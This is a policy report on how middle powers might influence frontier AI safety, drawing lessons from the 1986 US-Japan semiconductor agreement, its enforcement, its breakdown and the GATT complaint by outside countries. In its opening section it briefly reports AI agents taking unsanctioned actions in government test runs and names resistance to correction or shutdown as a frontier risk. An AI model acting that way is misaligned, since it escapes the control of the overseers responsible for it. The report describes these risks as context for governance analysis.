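# What the semiconductor trade conflicts teach middle powers about influencing frontier AI safety

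## Middle powers, frontier AI and the kinds of influence at issue

A handful of companies in the United States and China build the most capable AI systems. None of those companies is based in Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada, Singapore or the European Union, yet people and firms there use the systems and would suffer if one went badly wrong. What can these governments do about the safety of systems built abroad?

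Specialists disagree about whether middle powers can do much to influence frontier AI. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for research proposals worth about $10 million, starts from the premise that these states hold "real cards", namely their place in the chip supply chain, their capital and markets, their diplomacy and their skilled people. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who advises that programme, is more doubtful about domestic regulation, which he thinks was only ever a marginal way for such states to constrain the leading developers and has now become counterproductive. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out to test that sceptical case against the rules these governments have written.

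Their study also defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform many different tasks and that others can build products on, and frontier AI as the most capable of these models at any given time. The frontier moves as models improve, so legislators who want a fixed threshold have used the amount of computation that goes into training a model. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. Models near the frontier carry risks that narrower software does not, including help with biological or chemical weapons, offensive hacking, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. The last of these is no longer hypothetical. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded nineteen cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned action across ten of its test runs.

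### Who counts as a middle power

The phrase "middle power" comes from diplomacy, and scholars have never agreed on what it means. Patrick (2026), in *The Middle Power Moment*, writes of "systemically important, second-tier powers". The Spanish Institute for Strategic Studies (2026) cites his observation that nobody has agreed on criteria, thresholds or even a list of members. Robertson and Carr (2023), in *Is anyone a middle power?*, treat it as a mid-twentieth-century concept that no longer applies to the real world.

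Writers on AI use the phrase more narrowly. Leicht used it in early 2025 for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues object that wealth is the wrong test, since Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample. They define the group by position in the AI economy. By their definition, an AI middle power hosts no frontier developer and so cannot regulate model development, but its market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. They identify frontier developers by applying the Californian threshold to outside estimates of training computation, as of 30 July 2026. France and Canada are the borderline cases. Mistral AI in Paris and the Canadian firm Cohere both train general-purpose models, but on those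 estimates both fall below the threshold.

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London institute Chatham House, instead defines middle powers by intention, as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence how others develop, deploy and govern it. That leaves out a country that has something others need but no particular ambition to use it. Position is a better starting point for studying influence because it covers what a government could use, whether or not it wants to. But the definition also needs to account for industry. The Netherlands appears in the twenty-jurisdiction sample only through the EU, although its most important asset in this field is a factory product and has little to do with regulation. In this report, a middle power is a state or bloc that hosts no leading AI developer but has a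 market, industry, expertise or diplomatic weight that others need.

Countries that fit this description do not necessarily have enough in common to act together. Elbridge Colby, the US under secretary of defense for policy, argued in July 2026 that they have no coherent basis for alignment, according to GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*

### Safety standards, access and oversight

"Influence" covers several things that governments want from frontier developers and their home states, and a country can have one of them without the others.

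A say in safety standards means helping to decide which tests a model should face and which safeguards are adequate. The UK has had some success by pioneering the AI safety institute, which other governments copied. Eleven of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied now have such an institute or an equivalent body. This kind of influence has been more certain with governments than with companies. In the UK, Japan and Canada, the state does the testing itself, and developers take part by agreement.

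Dependable access means being able to count on using the best models next year, on terms known in advance. In 2026 the American developer Anthropic opened Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government directed the company to cut off all foreign access, which it later restored (Winter-Levy et al., 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*).

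Oversight of developers is the most demanding aim because it requires legal authority over a foreign company. The clearest example is the EU's AI Office, which can request information from a model's provider, run its own evaluations, require the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability or order its withdrawal from the European market. Schwab and colleagues found no other evaluation body in their sample with the power to act on its findings.

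These aims can also conflict. A government that presses hard for oversight puts its access at risk, because it gives developers a reason to launch late in its market or stay out of it. A government that fears losing access may keep quiet about standards. The aims also require different means. Technical expertise may be enough to shape a testing method, but secure access depends on whether the supplier's home government would lose something by withholding it. Several middle powers have this leverage through their role in the chip supply.

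### How an AI model depends on chips

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers. Developers find those numbers by running enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusting it slightly each time, which takes months on many thousands of specialised processors. Answering users' questions takes more processors. Developers rarely make these processors themselves and depend on a supply chain that crosses a dozen borders.

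Chipmaking begins with engineers laying out the billions of switches on a processor, mostly at American companies such as Nvidia and mostly with American design software, though British processor designs are also widely used. A factory then builds the chip in layers on a thin polished disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, it lays down a film of material, coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, prints a pattern by shining light through a stencil or off a patterned mirror, and etches away what the pattern does not protect. The printing step is called lithography. The Netherlands makes the machines for its most advanced form, extreme ultraviolet (EUV), with optics from Germany. Dutch and Japanese firms both make machines for the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) form. Japan and the United States make much of the equipment for coating, etching and inspection. The wafers and light-sensitive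 chemicals come largely from Japan, with other suppliers in Germany, South Korea and Taiwan.

The most advanced processors are made mainly in Taiwan, but also in South Korea and the United States. A processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so manufacturers mount stacks of fast memory beside it. These stacks, called high-bandwidth memory, are made of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. South Korea is the leading producer, and the United States also makes them. The finished parts are then installed by the tens of thousands in data centres, which need enough power and cooling. American and Chinese companies run the largest data centres, in their own countries and increasingly abroad.

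Some stages of this chain are chokepoints, meaning they have very few suppliers, which buyers cannot quickly replace or design around. EUV lithography is the standard example. Data centres, by contrast, can be built wherever there is land, electricity and money.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a supply chain in which the American industry relies on lithography systems, optics, materials, wafers and memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea, while those countries rely on American processors, models and cloud services. Japan's Noetra project, backed by 44 companies and organisations, aims to produce Japanese models for robots and factories, an area where the country's industrial data is a real strength. But it plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia processors, all subject to American law.

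### Export controls and leverage

That reach works mainly through export controls, government rules that ban the sale of certain goods, software or services abroad or require a licence for it. The government can grant a licence, refuse it, or grant it on conditions. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes how a great power can attach conditions to export approvals to bind other states to its side and shut its rival out of their markets. The rules can also change quickly. In 2025 the United States began to require a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then reversed the decision.

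A state ordinarily controls what leaves its own territory, but the US foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods that companies make abroad with American technology or software. If a firm in Japan uses American software to build a chipmaking machine there and sells it to a customer in a third country, the sale may need a licence from Washington even though the machine never crosses the US border. The rule has force because the firm usually needs American components, software and customers more than it needs the one sale. Brookings notes that such rules already cover some chipmaking equipment from outside the United States. A middle power with a chokepoint on its soil may therefore share control over it with the United States.

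Leverage is the ability to change another state's decision because that state would lose something it values. A scarce product gives its supplier leverage only if the other side believes the supplier would withhold it and the supplier can withstand retaliation. Brookings notes that Washington could respond to a joint effort by middle powers with measures such as licence conditions on advanced processors, tighter terms in cloud contracts, pressure through security relationships and tariffs on semiconductors. It therefore advises middle powers to keep their supply positions in the background, as a reason for restraint on all sides, and never to use them as threats.

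Winter-Levy and his co-authors put more weight on chokepoints. They sort possible futures by how fast AI advances and how far the best models stay ahead of cheap alternatives, and conclude that a position at a supply-chain chokepoint is valuable in almost all of them. It is most valuable where progress is fast and the gap is wide, since the United States would then have both the means and the motive to ration its best systems. Leicht's *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* adds that frontier companies may not bother to offer their full range of products to a country without profitable industries that use AI, whatever its government has to bargain with.

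Both sides want the interdependence to exist and be visible, but they disagree about whether a government should ever mention it in a negotiation.

### The investment gap

Middle powers could in principle avoid all this by building their own frontier models, but the obstacle is the scale of spending. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds up the 2026 capital spending plans of five American companies to as much as $828 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI. Part of this pays for things other than AI, but data centres and chips are driving the growth. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the 2026 figure for the four largest spenders at nearly three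 times its 2024 level.

Europe's main public response is a programme of "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI. According to Brookings, the European Commission opened a tender in July 2026 for up to seven of them, offering up to €10 billion of public money and hoping to attract at least €20 billion more from private investors. The total would be roughly $35 billion, about 4% of what the five American companies may spend in a single year.

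Investment in AI companies is just as lopsided. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), AI firms in the United States received $285.9 billion in private investment in 2025. Firms in the United Kingdom received $5.9 billion, those in France $4.4 billion, Canada $4.3 billion, South Korea and Singapore $1.8 billion each, and Japan $1.1 billion. Chinese firms received $12.4 billion, but that figure excludes state funds, which by one estimate put $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

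Pooling money would narrow the gap. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies could build frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, well below what Amazon alone plans to spend in 2026. The G7 countries without the United States could raise that much but so far have not, and a joint model trained on American processors would still be exposed to American export controls. Chatham House considers full self-sufficiency in AI impossible even for the United States and China. Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to deepen smaller nations' already dangerous dependence.

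### Why the chip disputes are a useful comparison

Governments have faced a version of this problem before. In the 1980s Japan was the world's strongest supplier of DRAM, but it relied on the United States for its defence and much of its export trade. Washington pressed it into a trade agreement in 1986, and countries that had no part in the negotiations had to work out how to respond to a deal that affected the price and supply of chips they needed. The United States has since put similar pressure on Dutch and Japanese makers of chipmaking equipment. Japan's experience bears most directly on states that hold a scarce supply today. Countries like Canada and Singapore, which buy most of what they need in this field, are in a position closer to that of the governments outside the deal.

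## How the United States won chip concessions from Japan

In 1978 American companies made about 70% of the world's DRAM and Japanese companies less than 30%. By 1986 the American share had fallen to 20% and the Japanese share had risen to about 75%. That year the Japanese government agreed to stop its chipmakers from selling cheaply abroad and to help foreign firms win a fifth of Japan's chip market. The DRAM shares come from *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996), a study by an economist who worked for the White House Council of Economic Advisers during part of the dispute.

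### Why Japan gave way

The dispute grew out of a slump. American shipments of personal computers had risen fivefold in three years, then fell by 8% in 1985, just after makers of memory chips had expanded for a boom. The price of a 256K DRAM, a memory chip that stores about 256,000 bits, dropped from $31 to $3 between early 1984 and mid-1985. Companies in both countries lost money and laid off workers. But the large Japanese electronics groups had bank backing and kept investing, while most American firms left the DRAM business. Of those that sold DRAMs to others, only Texas Instruments and Micron, a small firm in Idaho, stayed. IBM and AT&T kept making them for their own use.

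A US government study that Irwin cites attributed three-quarters of the 1985 fall in American chipmakers' revenue to weak demand and a quarter to lost market share. American trade law offered remedies for unfair trade, but none for weak demand or for rivals whose banks were willing to wait for returns. The chipmakers used two of the unfair-trade remedies.

On 14 June 1985 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' lobby, filed a petition under Section 301, the law that lets the US government retaliate against foreign trade practices it judges unfair. Its main evidence was that American firms had 83% of chip sales at home, 55% in Europe and 47% in other foreign markets, but only 11% in Japan. Japan had abolished its formal import quotas a decade earlier, and the SIA could not name a government rule then in force that kept American chips out. It blamed "buy Japan"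 attitudes and the big electronics groups' habit of buying from themselves and one another.

Several economists in the administration thought the case was weak. In 1982 the US Trade Representative, the president's trade negotiator, had talked the industry out of a similar petition. But Congress had since widened Section 301 to cover anything that denied American firms "fair and equitable market opportunities". The trade deficit had also grown, and the White House wanted a visible campaign to open foreign markets so that Congress would not pass a harsher bill. This time the Trade Representative took up the petition within a month.

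Ten days after the SIA filed, Micron lodged a dumping complaint against four Japanese exporters of the older 64K DRAM. Dumping means selling goods abroad below cost or below the home price. In September Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor made the same complaint about EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents when the power is off. In December the US Commerce Department opened a case on DRAMs of 256K and above without waiting for a company to complain. Clyde Prestowitz, the Commerce official who proposed this, later wrote that "shock treatment" was needed to get negotiating leverage.

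The dumping cases put more pressure on Japan than the Section 301 petition did, because their outcome was close to automatic. Under Section 301, a president can decide not to retaliate. In a dumping case, officials compare prices with a benchmark on a fixed timetable, and duties follow if they find both dumping and injury to an American industry. In March 1986 the Commerce Department announced provisional dumping margins of 20% to 109% on the newer DRAMs and 22% to 188% on EPROMs. These margins measured the gap between the actual price and the "fair" one, and importers immediately had to post a bond for these amounts. Commerce built the benchmark from estimated costs plus a profit of at least 8%, so a profitable firm could still be found guilty of dumping. Irwin notes that the one Japanese company to supply verifiable profit figures on 64K chips had earned more than 8%.

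The final rulings were due around the end of July, which gave the negotiators a deadline. In May the House of Representatives voted 408 to 5 to urge retaliation if the talks failed. In late June the deputy Trade Representative told the Japanese that the cabinet was ready to retaliate. Irwin thinks this warning was a bluff, though a very credible one.

Under Section 301, the United States could retaliate against any Japanese export, including the computers and televisions made by the same companies that made the chips. CSIS's short history *Japan's Semiconductor Industrial Policy from the 1970s to Today* attributes the concessions to Japan's fear of losing the American market entirely. Japan had a lot to lose, since in 1986 it sold Americans $58.6 billion more in goods than it bought from them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Plans Stiff Tariffs on Products From Japan* (1987).

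Japan's exporters also had a reason to prefer a deal, because they would keep the extra money if they agreed to raise prices, while the U.S. government would keep the money from a duty. Irwin points out in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (1996) that almost nobody except Micron wanted the duties to take effect. The duties would have made American computer makers pay more for memory than their foreign rivals, and American chipmakers would still have faced cheap Japanese chips in every other country.

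In Irwin's account, the defence alliance with Japan mostly held Washington back rather than giving it leverage. During talks in 1982, the State Department and the National Security Council would not let American negotiators even hint at retaliation, for fear of damaging the relationship. In the chip dispute, the Pentagon stayed neutral, partly because some of its officials wanted cheap Japanese components and good relations with an ally. This protection weakened when the State Department changed its mind. A Californian senator arranged for the SIA to meet George Shultz, the secretary of state, and its charts of market shares apparently convinced him.

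Washington did have security concerns about the chip industry. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 1987 that officials worried that if the United States lost mass production of memory chips, it might lose the rest of its microelectronics industry too. Japan's dependence on American military protection may well have made it more reluctant to defy Washington, but the documented pressure was commercial.

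### What Japan agreed to

The negotiators finished on 30 July 1986, and the two governments signed the deal on 2 September. The United States suspended its Section 301 case and the dumping cases, and Japan accepted obligations on prices and market access for five years. In October the United States notified the deal to the GATT, the body of world trade rules that preceded the World Trade Organization. The notified text, GATT's *Arrangement Concerning Trade in Semiconductor Products* (1986), is an exchange of notes.

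The deal set a price floor for Japanese chips sold in the United States. *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* (Bartl 1992) explains how it worked. Japanese exporters reported 35 kinds of data, including production costs, shipping and discounts, to Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which passed them to the Commerce Department. Every quarter, Commerce calculated a minimum price for each company and product by adding 8% for profit to the company's average cost. If it found chips entering the country below that price, it would show MITI the evidence and ask for consultations.

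The formula fitted the industry badly. Chipmakers get better at making a new chip as they produce more of it, so its unit cost falls quickly, and they usually set early prices with those later savings in mind. If a company's average cost last quarter was $2.00, its price floor would be $2.16, even if the chip now cost $1.50 to make.

The SIA also insisted on an end to dumping in every other country, because otherwise Japanese firms would move their cheap chips to Europe and Asia and take American firms' customers there. Early in 1986 MITI had offered a price floor for exports to the United States alone, which the SIA had rejected. The final agreement was much weaker on other countries than on the United States. For American sales, Japan promised "appropriate actions" to prevent low prices. For other markets, both governments recognised the need to prevent dumping, and Japan undertook to monitor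 costs and export prices "as appropriate". The negotiators left open what Japan had to do if the monitoring revealed low prices. Washington believed Japan had to stop them, but MITI later denied any such obligation.

The public text gave no number for foreign access to the Japanese market. Japan promised to "impress upon" its chip buyers the need to take advantage of what foreign firms offered, and the two governments expected "gradual and steady" improvement. According to Bartl, Japan also agreed to set up an organisation to help foreign firms find customers, and gave American manufacturers access to Japanese government-sponsored research.

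The market-share figure was in a secret side letter because many American officials regarded a fixed share as a violation of free-trade principles and did not want one in public. Clayton Yeutter, the Trade Representative, nevertheless asked for 20% when he met the MITI minister, Michio Watanabe, on 28 May 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. and Japan reached a chip agreement* (1986) reported that the meeting lasted almost 14 hours and produced the basic accord.

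In the letter, which appears in The World and Japan's *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986) and in an appendix to Irwin's study, the Japanese government "recognizes the U.S. semiconductor industry's expectation" that foreign companies' sales will grow to at least slightly above 20% of the Japanese market in five years. It considers that this "can be realized" and welcomes it, but the next sentence makes the outcome depend on competition, the efforts of sellers and buyers, and both governments. Because of this careful wording, a Japanese official could read the 20% figure as a forecast while an American chipmaker read it as a promise.

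The Trade Representative's office kept the letter from other American agencies, although the Financial Times had already printed part of it. Irwin observes that the secrecy affected the two countries differently. Japan denied guaranteeing anyone a market share, while the United States held Japan to the 20% figure but could not show the text publicly.

### How the agreement broke down

MITI had promised higher export prices and more sales by foreign firms in Japan, but private companies set the prices and bought the chips. The ministry had no legal power to make a firm cut its output. It could publish demand forecasts, urge firms not to exceed them, and delay export licences. Japan's chipmakers felt that MITI had abandoned them in the negotiations, and many ignored its guidance at first. One of the least cooperative was reportedly the Japanese subsidiary of Texas Instruments.

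The Commerce Department issued its first price floors in August 1986, using old cost data, and by late September the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled while prices elsewhere stayed low. Traders reportedly bought chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and drove them over the border. A car boot could hold about 25,000 chips, so a difference of $2 each could save a buyer more than $40,000 a trip.

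In February 1987 Japan's trade ministry, MITI, asked chipmakers to cut output by 10% because it knew no other way to raise prices. The US Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) accused it of creating artificial shortages. Irwin finds the complaint baffling, because the SIA's own demands naturally led to a smaller supply. Prestowitz thought it a supreme irony that American free-traders had in effect asked Japan to organise a cartel.

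In March 1987 the Central Intelligence Agency lured sales agents of the Japanese firm Oki Electric into selling DRAMs in Hong Kong below the floor price, and American officials showed the invoices to Japanese negotiators as evidence. The foreign share of Japan's chip market had barely risen, from 8.5% just before the agreement to 8.6% in the second half of 1986. On 19 March the Senate voted 93 to 0 for a resolution calling on the administration to force compliance.

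Eight days later President Reagan announced that he would retaliate because of Japan's "inability to enforce" the agreement (Reagan Library 1987). In his proclamation of 17 April, he made the legal finding that Japan had not met its commitments and that this was "unjustifiable and unreasonable", with no allowance for inability (Reagan 1987). He imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese laptop and desktop computers, televisions and power tools, which American buyers could mostly get elsewhere. Officials assigned $135 million of the total to dumping in third countries and $165 million to the lack of progress on market access.

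The retaliation was small, at about half of one per cent of the previous year's trade gap with Japan, but Irwin describes it as the first and largest of its kind against Japan since the war. It also gave MITI an authority over firms that Japanese law did not. Firms began to follow the ministry's directives, and some MITI officials were reportedly pleased. Bartl cites Japanese executives who complained that the ministry was now demanding cuts of 50%.

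Low-priced sales abroad largely stopped within months. Reagan lifted $51 million of the sanctions in June and another $84 million in November. In his November statement, held by the Reagan Library, he claimed that retaliation had made Japan comply. The remaining $165 million, imposed over market access, stayed in place until 1991. Japan stopped monitoring prices in third countries sooner, after the European Community complained and a GATT panel ruled against the practice in 1988.

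### The windfall and the computer makers' revolt

Japanese firms cut production just as demand for computers recovered. Memory chips normally get cheaper every year, but the American price of a 256K DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Bartl cites much steeper rises, up to eightfold for some chips. Surging demand, the industry's move to a new generation of chips, and a natural disaster at a Hitachi factory also raised prices.

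Japanese exporters profited greatly from the shortage. Irwin cites market analysts who estimated their 1988 profits on the newer one-megabit DRAM alone at $1.2 billion. He also reports rough estimates by Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott that, because of the agreement, American chip producers gained $260 million, foreign producers gained $835 million, and American consumers lost $1.2 billion. By those estimates, the United States had a net loss of about $940 million. Texas Instruments and Micron were the only American DRAM makers left to benefit. Both did very well, and Micron's sales rose sixfold in two years. South Korean firms, which the agreement did not bind, used the high prices to enter the market faster.

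MITI intervened less from 1989, yet American DRAM prices stayed well above the official floors. Irwin thinks the production limits may have taught Japanese firms to restrict output together. If he is right, the agreement helped create a cartel that could keep prices high without the floors.

American computer makers paid for much of this. Bartl reports an estimate that memory came to account for nearly half the cost of a small computer. Sun Microsystems had a five-month backlog for one of its workstations, and Hewlett-Packard delayed a new desktop machine. Chip users had complained since the first price floors in 1986, but their trade association also included chipmakers and could not organise against the deal.

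In early 1989 the heads of IBM, Tandem and Hewlett-Packard set up their own lobby, the Computer Systems Policy Project, and other computer companies paid $50,000 each to join. Like the SIA, it had a small staff and relied on chief executives who went to see politicians in person. The group wanted the price rules removed. The Trade Representative's office now faced opposite demands from two American industries and told them to settle the matter between themselves.

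They did so in October 1990. The compromise would end the price floors and the routine collection of cost data but keep the 20% target, with an extra year to reach it. The new agreement that the governments signed in June 1991 followed this compromise closely. Japan had at first denied that it needed another agreement, but it let the 20% figure move from the side letter into the main text in exchange for an end to the remaining sanctions.

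The foreign share of Japan's chip market rose from 13.4% in early 1991 to 20.2% in the last quarter of 1992, which surprised nearly everybody. MITI had surveyed companies' purchasing plans and pressed them to buy more foreign chips. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Absurd “20% Share Problem”* describes a buyer at a large carmaker who complained that he had to buy foreign chips at the government's request even if they might end up in the ocean.

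### Did the agreement help American industry?

Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concluded that the price floor did more harm to American industrial interests than to Japanese ones. About 90% of the memory output it protected was Japanese. It did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers bought memory more cheaply than their American rivals did. Irwin, who is nearly as critical, argues that American chipmakers recovered because they left memory for microprocessors and custom chips, which were more profitable and grew faster, and that the agreement had little to do with it. No American firm returned to DRAM. Several companies tried to set up a joint producer called U.S. Memories in 1989, but it collapsed within months because too few others would invest or promise to buy from it.

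Bartl also criticizes the DRAM rules, but he credits the agreement with reviving the American makers of EPROMs. American firms were still making EPROMs when the price floor took effect, so it could protect them. Most had already abandoned DRAM, and higher prices were not enough to bring them back to a business that needed enormous new factories.

The market-access clause was arguably more successful. The foreign share of Japan's chip market rose from 8.5% to 20.2%. Japan bought about 39% of the world's chips in the early 1990s, so the increase was worth roughly 4.5% of world chip sales, and most of it went to American companies. It is less clear whether the agreement caused the increase. *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, credits partnerships between private companies and says they succeeded despite the government's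 policy. But it also says that a statement in the 1991 agreement set off the wave of partnerships.

Irwin reports that the detailed sales figures largely fail to support another explanation, that Japanese buyers simply wanted more of the products American firms made best, such as Intel's microprocessors. The economist Kenneth Flamm reached a similar view, according to Parsons (1999), in *Stylized Facts of Firm-Level Investment Behavior in the Semiconductor Industry*. Pressure from MITI probably explains a good part of the gain. The clause that most embarrassed free-traders in Washington helped American chipmakers more than the price rules did.

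### How much of Japan's decline it explains

Japanese companies had 51% of world chip sales in 1988, according to CSIS. By 2023 their share was below 10%, and none was among the ten largest chip companies (Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong 2025, *Chips in Japan*). CSIS argues that the price floor and the 20% target made Japanese companies less competitive and let American, South Korean and other firms take most of the market.

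If the 20% target cost Japanese firms about 4.5% of world sales, it directly accounts for only around a tenth of the fall. The price rules did not leave them short of money either. Parsons's figures for chip investment by NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba and Fujitsu add up to about ¥160 billion in 1986, a slump year, and ¥473 billion in 1990, still below the 1984 peak of ¥549 billion. Toshiba, the largest DRAM maker, did invest cautiously, but the figures do not show that the agreement crippled the industry.

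The agreement may have done more damage indirectly. High prices gave new rivals time to establish themselves, and South Korea overtook Japan in DRAM in 1998. Parsons describes work by Sumita and Shin, who argued that the agreement also led Japanese firms to invest too much in DRAM, which took about 60% of their capital spending in the years around 1990. If so, the profits of 1988 helped commit the industry to a product that was about to become less important.

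The effect of the strong yen is hard to separate from all this because the yen rose at the same time. In the Plaza Accord of September 1985, the largest Western economies and Japan agreed to bring down the dollar. The yen rose quickly, which made Japanese chips more expensive abroad and cut into the profits that paid for new factories. Japan's share of world sales kept rising until 1988, although part of that increase may be a currency effect, since a stronger yen raises the dollar value of chips sold in Japan.

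Negrine and colleagues write much more about what companies did in the following two decades. Japanese memory chips suited large computers that had to run reliably for many years, but the growth was in personal computers, whose makers wanted cheap parts. Chip design and manufacturing were also becoming separate businesses. Design firms feared that Japanese manufacturers would copy their work, while the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could promise never to compete with its customers because its charter stopped it from selling its own chips. Japan's big electronics groups held on to a broad range of products, and they had less money to invest after the country's asset bubble burst in the early 1990s.

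The Japanese government recognized some of these problems. In 2001 it put more than $300 million into a shared factory for 11 companies, intended to separate chip design from manufacturing, but many firms could not or would not adapt. MITI had also been limited in 1986 by what firms could or would do.

The timing also suggests that the agreement was not the main cause of the Japanese chip industry's decline. Its price rules had ended by 1991, and the whole arrangement was due to expire in July 1996, but much of the decline came later. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the agreement had "completed its role". The agreement probably helped Japan's rivals to get started and encouraged Japanese firms to stay in memory too long, but business choices and new competitors explain more of the fall. Japanese suppliers of chipmaking materials and equipment faced the same exchange rate and trade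 disputes, and they remain strong today.

### What the dispute teaches other governments

A large market share gave Japan very little bargaining power in 1986. DRAM was a standard product in oversupply, and Japanese firms needed to keep selling it to pay for their factories. Threatening to withhold DRAM would have hurt them first. They also had far more to lose in the American market than chip sales. Two years later their share was about as high, but DRAM was scarce, and American companies realized how much they depended on it. Some suspected Japanese suppliers of holding back chips in revenge. Irwin thinks it more likely that the suppliers were serving their oldest customers first, and nothing in his account suggests that Tokyo tried to use the shortage as leverage. A government assessing whether its position in the chip supply gives it leverage should ask how long buyers could manage without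 its product and what else the buyers' government could take away.

Japan accepted the side letter's loose wording partly because it looked safer than a firm commitment, but Washington treated the "expectation" as a target and punished Japan for missing it. The 1991 text was more careful and described the 20% as "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor". When the share slipped to about 18% in mid-1993, the Trade Representative still called for emergency consultations. Because ambiguity favours the side that can retaliate, a middle power should be wary of a vague American assurance of access to frontier models, as it will rarely have the means to enforce its own reading. It should also not promise results that depend on private firms unless it has the legal power to direct them, whether the promise concerns chip exports or the behaviour of AI developers.

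Japanese diplomacy could not get the price rules removed, but American computer makers succeeded about two years after they organised. Japanese firms and their association spent $3.8 million on lawyers and lobbying in the United States between 1985 and 1987, but the legal procedures gave them little room to influence the outcome. The computer makers employed American voters, campaigned in Washington, and could show that the policy was hurting an American industry larger than the one it protected.

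Business ties across the border had a similar but less visible effect. Texas Instruments, which had factories in Japan, would not join the dumping complaints. Andrew Dick, an economist who commented on Irwin's study, argued that such ties weakened the push for protection. He cited an earlier count of 52 research, technology and production agreements between American chipmakers and their Japanese competitors at the time of the negotiations.

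Such allies have their own aims, though. The computer makers wanted cheaper memory and had little objection to the 20% target, so the price rules disappeared and the target became part of the official text. They also did nothing effective until the shortage had cost them a lot of money. A middle power that objects to American controls on chips or AI models may find American companies that also object, but it should expect their help only against the parts that cost those companies money.

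## How countries outside the US-Japan deal responded

Singapore's electronics factories paid about $1.80 for a DRAM chip before the 1986 agreement and at least $2.70 about a year later. Neither Singapore nor the other places that depended on Japanese memory chips took part in the talks. Five of them described their losses to a panel of three trade experts, whose report is GATT's *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988).

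In Singapore, the wait for chips grew from the usual four to six weeks to as long as three months. Small assembly firms suffered most because they had no long-term contracts with Japanese suppliers and could not hold large stocks. Hong Kong bought about 30% of its integrated circuits from Japan and reported that the price of a 256K DRAM rose by 20% to 50% between July 1986 and July 1987. Some Japanese exporters there could not get licences in time, so local companies had to find other suppliers, often at higher cost. Brazil reported price rises of 10% to 25%. Australian computer makers said the price of their memory chips had risen from A$4.16 to A$6.20 in a few months, more than exchange rates could explain. Australia also feared that manufacturers would stop investing in products that needed advanced chips if supply was so easy to disrupt.

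These governments were arguing a case, and their price figures are hard to interpret because demand for chips was also recovering. The panel thought the price data were unclear but saw some evidence that Japanese export prices had risen. The United States pointed out that the European Community, which brought the case, was also accusing Japanese firms of selling chips in Europe at up to 30% below cost. The delays are easier to trace to the agreement. In January 1987 Japan lowered the value above which chip shipments needed a licence from ¥1 million to ¥50,000, and the number of applications almost doubled.

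### The European Community's complaint

The European Community, the forerunner of today's EU, complained to GATT about Japan's controls on its exporters in October 1986, a month after Japan and the United States signed their deal. After two rounds of consultations failed, the Community asked for a panel in February 1987. The GATT Council agreed on 15 April, two days before President Reagan imposed tariffs on Japan for controlling its exporters too loosely.

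The European Community mainly objected to Japan's monitoring of chip prices in third countries. It relied on Article XI of the GATT, which forbids governments from restricting exports except through duties, taxes or charges. It also cited Article VI, which allows countries to put duties on dumped imports that harm their industries. It argued that only the importing country could decide whether cheap chips did it more harm than good. It added that Japan was secretive about the scheme and favoured American firms in the Japanese market.

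Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, Singapore and Brazil made submissions on the Community's side. Canada added two legal arguments, and the Community adopted both. South Korea had reserved the right to take part but made no submission.

Japan replied that its monitoring was "mere watching". It said that the trade ministry, MITI, had never refused a licence because of a low price, and that no firm faced a penalty for ignoring MITI's requests. It argued that companies had stopped selling below cost because they had learned that dumping led to trade disputes. Japan suggested that some of them found it convenient to blame MITI when they failed to deliver to foreign customers. It added that Japanese society was "not so feudalistic" that firms would readily obey a request.

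This was hard to reconcile with what Japan had told Washington. In April 1987, hoping to avoid sanctions, Japan had given the Americans a paper describing its efforts to enforce the agreement. In the paper, it said that MITI had used "administrative guidance" (informal instructions to companies) to cut production to 23% and then 32% below its late-1986 level. It also described stricter export licensing. The Community quoted the paper at length to the panel.

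The Community also replied that a request without legal force can be completely effective if companies expect an order to follow when they refuse. It argued that if GATT covered only binding rules, it would favour countries whose governments preferred to work through informal pressure.

### When a "voluntary" measure counts as a restriction

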